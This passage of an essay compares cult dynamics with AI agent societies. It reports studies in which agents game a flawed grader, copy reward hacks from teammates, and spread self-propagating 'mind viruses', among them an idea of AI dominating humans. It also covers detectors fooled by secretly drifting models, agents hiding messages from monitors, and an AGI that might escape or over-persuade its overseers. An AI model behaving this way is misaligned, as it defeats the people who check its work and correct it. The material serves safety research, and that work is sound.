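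People could steer these posts through OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, which uses text files to set an agent's personality, memory and rules for dealing with others. An owner who wanted a devout agent could describe one in those files. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) suggests that the religion came from prompts, from agents coordinating spontaneously, or from both. A model trained on human writing can also play along with a joke, so an agent may have written a sermon without believing any of it.

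*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for signs that Moltbook's agents were changing one another and found very few. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, but individual agents went on writing about different things. They did not adapt to votes on their posts or to the agents they talked with, and none stayed influential for long. A Moltbook agent lost little if the others ignored it, unlike a new student at Bennington. But Li and colleagues measured how similar posts were in wording and meaning, so they could have missed a few agents that took up a new aim and otherwise posted as before.

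### Ideas bred to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing Mallen's route. They define a mind virus as an idea that gets the agents who adopt it to pass it on. To create such ideas, they had a model write instructions for spreading a cause, measured how well the instructions worked, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations.

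In Papadopoulos and colleagues' first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to win the others over to a cause by private message. An agent counted as converted if its memory file clearly argued for the cause at the end. A love of whales spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which began a project to preserve whale sounds and planned to contact researchers, although they had no email. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few causes spread far when the first agent could message only one other. Much of the success in groups without this limit therefore came from the first agent's persistence, and the converts did less to recruit others.

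In the second experiment, ideas passed along a chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost everything except what they had saved in files. Each convert then met a new agent, for up to ten meetings in a row. Some ideas lasted through all ten with their content mostly intact, while others kept spreading but changed meaning. One began as the claim that AI agents owed their existence to American technology and ended as a reminder that they ran on Linux. An argument for AI rights became a custom of treating each new agent as a real mind.

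Agents tended to restate messages in a form other agents would accept more easily. In these chains, the instruction to pass something on lasted longer than the aim it was supposed to serve, which complicates Mallen's argument. The agents' existing values seem to have acted as a weak correction. Messages kept their content better if they included an instruction to copy them word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also asked converts questions that the original message had not covered. When asked for tips on shutting down outdated agents, one agent from a chain about AI welfare replied, "I'm not the right mind to advise you on this". Someone whose values had changed would also apply them to new cases, but the agent had just read files that argued for those values, which may explain its reply.

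Other results suggest that where an agent stored a message greatly affected whether it spread. When a message asked agents to do something, such as save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, converts that had stored it in the file that loads as part of their instructions converted the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for converts that had stored it in an ordinary file, mostly because they overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread it. At those rates, an idea would keep spreading if each convert met at least two new agents in the first case, or six in the second.

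Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to convert. This may be because agents with work to do often focused on it and didn't pass the message on, so any similarity to the Heaven's Gate recruits who had little else to do may be superficial. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all of the spread. On a private copy of Moltbook, the same breeding method failed to produce an idea that spread well through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread such ideas on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

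### Cheating in a group

Cheating is easier to study than ideology because researchers can check the work. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately took up the aims of a collective, and there is no public evidence that any of them alerted a human. Anderson cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation) that the agents probably would not have found the collective unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The collective may therefore have attracted agents already inclined to cheat and given them a justification. It is as hard here as in human groups to tell whether the group changed its members or attracted ones who already shared its aims.

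The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which the researchers could follow every agent. Google DeepMind gave 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro different mathematical personas and 71 conjectures to prove. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library that automatically published every accepted proof. The researchers told them not to cheat and that cheats would earn no credit.

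The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the automatic grader and recorded it in its memory for future runs. Others found its false proofs in the library, worked out the trick and saved it in their notes. Within half an hour, no problems were left. Nine agents dismissed the rules outright, five cheated after first refusing, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed.

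The 14% who cheated therefore made up over a third of the 38 agents that knew what was going on. The five converts are the most informative because they had refused at first. One decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff" after seeing others cheat without consequences. Another saw the problems disappearing and wrote that it had to cheat faster. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents were running out of work. The first of these two had changed its mind about whether anyone would enforce the rule, and the second seems to have been responding to competition. Both could have started cheating without valuing honesty any less than before, though perhaps neither had valued it much.

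The agents that objected had seen the same library. One confirmed that the trick worked but declined to use it. It posted a warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott or asked for the cheats to lose their credit. During the run, nobody monitored the address where they sent their complaints. Similar behaviour appeared in repeated runs. But DeepMind had set out to watch a group collaborate, so this case doesn't show how many of these agents would have cheated without seeing another agent do it.

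### Vaid's experiments

Vaid (2026) made that comparison in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade bypassing the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

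Agents working alone broke the rules 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
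| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Asch's students conformed much more when three people contradicted them than when one did, but for these models a single example produced most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that a different study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's resistance may depend on the setting.

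An accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a method. Permission mattered even without an example: 44% of lone agents cheated when they were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 6% of team agents with an empty record and no such statement. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%, which suggests that the method mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

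Agents often wrote that the record showed the approach was acceptable. Vaid warns that such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior. If their stated reasoning is accurate, it resembles Nguyen's application capture, because the agents still meant to follow the rules but used the record to judge what the rules allowed.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating most when nobody had yet approved the cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat was labeled as accepted. With no labels and one cheat visible, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second.

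To track the spread over a longer distance, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds. Across all networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These two figures may exaggerate the neighbours' influence, because agents given a problem that was easy to cheat on would have been more likely both to cheat and to have cheating neighbours, so the experiments that assigned agents to different records are stronger evidence.

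Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. The first group could still see their own earlier cheating, so they may have been imitating themselves. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

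The cheating spread quickly among Vaid's agents and mostly disappeared once they could no longer see the example. The Bennington graduates, by contrast, kept their convictions after they left college. An agent that loads the same memory file every morning is harder to classify, because it might behave for years as if it had a value, and deleting the file would be the only way to find out whether it did.

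### Agents that keep learning

Deleting a file would not help if the habit had reached an agent's weights. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four open models information about how a set of coding tasks worked, then trained them on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Training made reward hacking more common, and the hacking then spread from these models to other agents. Even small models got stronger ones to cheat. A habit can therefore start in one agent's weights and spread to a second agent through what the second agent reads. If developers then trained the second agent on its own accepted work, the habit might enter its weights too. Vaid calls it an open problem whether a cheating solution that was accepted and entered a training set would do lasting harm.

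Mallen points out that an agent can't easily pass a message to its successors through training based on human feedback, because people decide what to reinforce. Training on recent conversations and code gives it a much more direct route. Wang and colleagues' proof covers only agents that retrain on their own output without human feedback. Training may also affect how readily agents follow one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents was an important reason they deferred to the group.

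A brain-like AGI might pick up ideas less easily than a language model does. Byrnes expects it to copy people only when it has a reason to, and the same presumably goes for copying other AGIs. A note in praise of whales would make it care about whales only if its own drives made that rewarding, for example if it admired the agent that wrote the note and wanted that agent's approval. Even if programmers left out such social drives, notes could still change its beliefs, including those about which rules are enforced.

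Once a brain-like AGI acted on a note, the effect could last much longer. Suppose the AGI gets reward for passing tests, reads about a cheat that worked, tries it and passes. On Byrnes's account, the reward would make cheating more attractive the next time, even if the note were gone. Good habits could last in the same way if the AGI got reward for reporting a faulty test. If developers merged what many copies had learned into one system, a habit could reach all of them without any copy having to persuade another. Vaid could go back to agents that had never seen a cheat by starting a new session, but the developers of a brain-like AGI could do so only if they had saved a copy from before it learned to cheat.

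## Ways of keeping outside correction

Most members of high-control groups eventually leave, usually without organised help, even though people can't restore a saved copy of themselves. Stuart Wright asked 45 people who had left voluntarily how their leaving began. They described time away from the group, a close relationship that competed with it, its failure to transform the world as promised, and leaders who did not live by their own teaching. Time away can put members back in touch with people who disagree with the group and who can give them a place to stay, after isolation had cut them off from both. The group's warnings about outsiders do not apply to what members see their own leaders do.

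In Spain, 101 former members rated possible reasons for leaving on a scale from 0 to 5. Disillusion with the group or its leader averaged 3.4, restrictions on daily life 2.5, and action by family or friends 2.0. Ratings of the last reason were split, with a quarter of the former members giving it a 5 and 42% giving it a 0. Some may have had no relatives who were still in touch.

Former members may also prefer to remember leaving because they saw through the leader rather than because they were tired. The sociologist James Beckford, who interviewed former Moonies mainly in Britain, thought exhaustion, poor living conditions and resentment of the leaders' comforts mattered more in decisions to leave than changes in belief. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time, then left suddenly after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness.

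### Exit counselling

Ted Patrick, an official in California under Governor Ronald Reagan, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, after a group called the Children of God tried to recruit his son and nephew. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) reports that seizing members by force had almost disappeared from North America by the mid-1990s. Joseph Szimhart had worked on more than 300 cases, fewer than a tenth of which involved force. He stopped taking forcible cases in 1991, partly because he faced criminal charges over one that had failed. A jury later acquitted him.

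Forced deprogramming often failed. Kent and Szimhart cite Michael Langone's 1984 survey of 94 parents, in which a quarter to a third of forced deprogrammings ended with the member returning to the group. Some went back more committed, partly because leaders had told them to expect persecution and the kidnapping fulfilled that prediction. Deprogrammers could also make mistakes, and in 1992 one abducted the wrong woman.

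Exit counselling is voluntary. A relative contacts a counsellor, who learns about the group and teaches the family about it. The family then tries to persuade the member to meet the counsellor, and the member can end the meeting at any time. Counsellors first called this "voluntary deprogramming", but Cult Observer (1993) explains that "deprogramming" kept its bad associations even with "voluntary" in front of it. Counsellors also disagreed about how much pressure to use. Giambalvo, in *From Deprogramming to Thought Reform Consultation*, describes some who rely on techniques or promote a religious view, and others who offer information and take care not to manipulate the member, even if they hope he will leave.

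A forcible deprogrammer puts the member in a second closed environment for a few days, whereas an exit counsellor gives him another source of information that he can check and is free to reject. Kent and Szimhart consider exit counselling effective, but they have no controlled comparison, and a member who agrees to meet a counsellor may already be half ready to leave. They cite one detailed study of a five-day deprogramming in which the deprogrammers used force only at the start and rarely confronted the member afterwards. He left the Hare Krishna movement, and conversation may have been the main reason, as in exit counselling.

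### What governments have considered

Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly gave parents temporary legal control over adult children who had joined new religions. An Arizona organisation used these orders to remove more than 70 people from groups in little over a year. In 1977, a California appeals court threw out several orders and set much stricter conditions, and judges elsewhere became more cautious.

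In April 2025 the lower house of parliament in Victoria, Australia, ordered an inquiry into cults and "organised fringe groups". The inquiry committee's report, *Coercion and harm in high‑control groups* (2026), recommends against defining "cult" in law. It proposes a new crime of group-based coercion, based on a pattern of behaviour rather than on a group's beliefs. A member's apparent consent would be no defence if coercion had produced it. The committee asked the government to have the state's law reform commission work out the details by July 2028, and to introduce legislation by February 2029.

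A Parliament of Victoria inquiry into harmful groups received 291 submissions and 317 replies to an anonymous questionnaire. It reports that 82% of respondents had felt pressure to stay or feared punishment for leaving, and 78% had experienced isolation from family and friends. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures can't show how common such treatment is.

The rule about consent will be the hardest part of the law to write. It needs a test of coercion that doesn't depend on the member's decision to stay. Otherwise a court could treat any choice it found strange as coerced, which is the problem with Lalich's "bounded choice". The committee warned that a badly designed law could catch people taking part voluntarily or make criminals of victims. Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, accuses the inquiry of handling data carelessly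 and reaching biased conclusions. His evidence includes a leak of email addresses, which is a serious lapse but has little bearing on whether the conclusions are right.

No law has changed yet. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), presented on 29 July, contains 98 findings and 39 recommendations. The government has six months to respond and had published no response by the end of November. The committee lapses with the parliament that created it, so any legislation will be up to the next parliament.

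The report also lists three signs of a safe group: people know what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment, and they can leave without serious loss. Being able to express doubt applies most directly to an AI, because the threat of retraining could lead it to hide its doubts.

### Byrnes's truth-seeking AGI

The simplest safeguard against isolated reasoning is regular contact with people who are free to disagree. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes a brain-like AGI that could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to figure out how the world could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, then discuss the options with people and leave it to them to act. Byrnes calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" because, where an assistant that wanted to seem kind would agree to disagree, it would keep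 arguing when it thought someone was wrong about something important.

Byrnes sees two ways to give an AGI this kind of pride in the truth, much as there are two ways to become a proud wine expert. Someone might start by admiring people who love wine, or might love wine first and come to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route as a way to instill honesty, because flattery and lies can earn approval too. He prefers to start with a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in explaining things honestly. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, and admits that he may like the plan partly because it is familiar.

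If this plan worked, it would address both the isolation and the sycophancy that misled Eugene Torres. But Byrnes writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because his other ideas seem worse. He isn't sure how the second route works even in people, and worries that such a convoluted mechanism might break down in an AGI with unprecedented power. The AGI might also reach a wrong conclusion or fail to reach one, since people with this temperament disagree about many things. It might escape and act on its own conclusions if it cared too much about the future, or not work on what matters if it cared too little.

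People might also refuse to believe the AGI. Byrnes expects that protecting the world would require drastic and unwelcome action, which people would be tempted to put off. A good record in mathematics or forecasting would make the AGI more credible. Great skill at persuasion would help too, but he calls that a "double-edged sword" because the AGI could persuade people of a wrong conclusion just as easily.

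Speed also makes outside correction difficult. An AGI that thought 100 times faster than a person would do almost two years of thinking between weekly meetings with people. By then it might have settled so many questions that people could discuss only its conclusions. People would also have to be able to change its mind at these meetings. If it used them only to explain itself, it would correct people's mistakes without having its own corrected.

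### Different models, fresh instances and new data

A panel of different models is a better check than copies of one model, whose agreement is weak evidence. It helps less than the number of models suggests, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A panel may be more useful for finding disagreements than for settling questions by majority. When a model with different training disagrees, people know what to check, but no model will object to an error they all share. An AGI that chose its own panel could also pick models that tend to agree with it.

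Instances that haven't read the shared notes can help counter ideas that spread through them. In his 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests keeping several separate memory banks, running some instances without memory, and periodically deleting memories or returning to an earlier version of the model. He also suggests using a copy that can't access the shared memory to monitor the others. Vaid's experiments offer some support for this, because cheating mostly disappeared among agents that could no longer see the example.

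Each of these methods has drawbacks. An AI working on a large program may need to know why an earlier instance wrote part of it, and a monitor without the same background may not recognise a harmful change. Developers could instead ask an AI to read the memory and report anything suspicious, but Mallen points out that it might agree with what it read and say nothing. Keeping the memory in plain text would make it easier for people to inspect, though agents might hide messages in ordinary sentences. A fresh instance also has whatever faults the model had after training.

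Wang and colleagues expect agents that train only on their own writing to lose some behaviours, such as a refusal so rare that a training round may contain no examples of it. New outside data addresses this problem. If developers add 100 human-written examples of that refusal, the round will contain it. If they instead add 100 random human texts, and only one such text in 10,000 contains the refusal, there is about a 1% chance that any of them contains it. Outside data can therefore protect a rare behaviour much more easily if developers have thought of it.

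The data also has to be truly independent, since web pages that other models wrote may repeat the same mistakes. And an AI that decides what to read may ignore new material, as most of the Beijing students at first ignored foreign news.

### Firm lines

A fixed commitment protects against long arguments with unchecked steps. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the character the company wants its models to have, lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. It tells Claude to stay firm against a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of these lines, even one it came up with itself. Claude may grant that the argument is interesting and plausible and still decline to act on it. The constitution also says that if Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would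 be good, it should take this as a strong sign that it has been manipulated or compromised.

A commitment to distrust convincing arguments for helping someone seize power resembles the preemption that cult leaders use, since becoming convinced counts as a reason for suspicion. It can still be a good policy if very few such arguments are sound. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 of them, and ten are sound. It accepts all ten and correctly rejects 90% of the rest, which leaves 99 bad arguments that convince it. Only 10 of the 109 arguments it finds convincing are sound, or about 9%. If half of the 1,000 had been sound, about 91% of the convincing arguments would be sound, and the commitment would usually do harm.

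The main objection to fixed commitments is that they also block moral improvement. An AI built in 1750 with a firm commitment to respect property might have returned escaped slaves to their owners forever. Byrnes raises this problem in one of his dilemmas, and Lifton lists a doctrine that nobody may question as a mark of totalism. Anthropic concedes that the fixed limits it sets for its AI may feel wrong in some situations, or even be wrong.

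But a commitment about actions leaves an AI free to think and argue. The firm lines in Claude's constitution limit what Claude does and don't require it to bring about any outcome, so it can always keep to all of them by refusing. An AI with a firm rule against violence could have collected evidence and put it before people who could change the law, as Thomas Clarkson did, but it could not have joined John Brown's raid. This answers much of the objection if the list of commitments is short and covers only acts that almost nobody ever has good reason to commit. Arguing doesn't help if those in power refuse to listen, as the House of Representatives did with petitions against slavery, and the freedom to argue would not justify a long list of today's moral opinions.

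An AI can also get around a firm rule by reinterpreting it, even if the wording stays the same. An AI that had promised never to take control away from people might conclude that they were not really in control before, and that it was giving them freedom. Such reinterpretation would be harder if the AI judged each case by the ordinary meaning of the words, or asked people whether an action would break the rule.

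### Drift that correction cannot see

Correction can remove the drift that people notice and leave the rest. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. They imagine an AI with a long memory whose values sometimes shift. Developers restore the old values whenever their lie detectors find a shift, but the corrected AI may drift again later, and any shift the detectors can't find remains.

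In an invented example of how this could happen, 2% of the aligned agents drift each round in a way that inspectors can see, and 0.1% drift in a way they can't. With correction, inspectors immediately put an aligned agent in place of each one they catch.

| Of 1,000 agents | Visible drift, uncorrected | Hidden drift, uncorrected | Hidden drift, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 rounds | 838 | 42 | 95 |
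| After 1,000 rounds | 952 | 48 | 632 |

Correction reduces the total number of misaligned agents but increases the number that go undetected, because each replacement may also drift in a way inspectors can't see. Inspectors may also be falsely reassured, because they catch 20 agents in the first round but only about 7 per round by the end. The catch falls because fewer aligned agents remain to drift.

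This example assumes that all agents drift at the same rate. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, some agents drifted more slowly than others, and replacements took their traits from agents still in the population. Inspectors removed many of the fast drifters early, so drift slowed. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it fell about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. But when few agents were slow drifters at the start, hidden misalignment had more time to build up before drift slowed.

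Training against a detector is also dangerous because it can change the detector's readings as well as the AI's values. In a second simulation, each correction made the model slightly more aligned and the detector slightly less reliable. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the box away. The problem became much smaller when fooling the detector also made the model worse at its work.

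A model can learn to fool the tests used in its training, much as some people in Lifton's study confessed small faults to hide larger ones. Developers could make this harder by keeping some tests out of training. But if they discarded every model that failed those tests, they would still be selecting for models that could pass them, only more slowly.

The hypothesis depends on there being many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. But Clymer and colleagues point out that secret misalignment is also a narrow condition, since the AI has to keep performing well and passing every test. Their experiments were inconclusive. Ordinary further training barely changed one model's willingness to break the law to protect itself, while another's rose and then fell. They guess that the hypothesis is wrong, or that drift will be too slow to matter, partly because current models seem not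 to become secretly misaligned when nobody selects against it. Later models may be better at hiding misalignment, so this is only weak reassurance about them.

### When outsiders are wrong

All of these safeguards assume that outsiders know something the AI doesn't. But outsiders can be wrong. The American judges who handed adult members of new religions over to their parents were outsiders, and they took away the freedom they meant to protect. An AI that always gave way to its critics would take on their faults.

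A group can also mislead the outsiders who are supposed to correct it. In 1976 a nine-page manual appeared in several countries, advising deprogrammers to starve members and have sex with them. It was a forgery, and Kent and Szimhart describe evidence linking it to the Church of Scientology, whose members were among the deprogrammers' targets. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as genuine, in material for a conference on deprogramming, and condemned the practice a month later. There were good reasons to condemn kidnapping anyway, but some of the organisation's evidence apparently came from a group with a stake in its decision.

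A more capable mind could do this far more effectively, even without forging anything. Suppose people agree with 90% of an AGI's correct conclusions and 30% of its mistaken ones. Their agreement then triples the odds that a conclusion is correct. If the AGI learns to persuade them of 90% of both, their agreement is no longer evidence that a conclusion is correct, though the conversations may feel as friendly and open as before.

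People could protect their judgment by writing down what they think before they hear the AGI's argument, and by seeking the opinions of others who have never spoken to it. They could also check its predictions against events, which its arguments can't change. These precautions work best for questions of fact. If an AGI argued that deceiving people was sometimes kind, no prediction could settle whether it was right, and people who had never spoken to it might object only because the idea was new.
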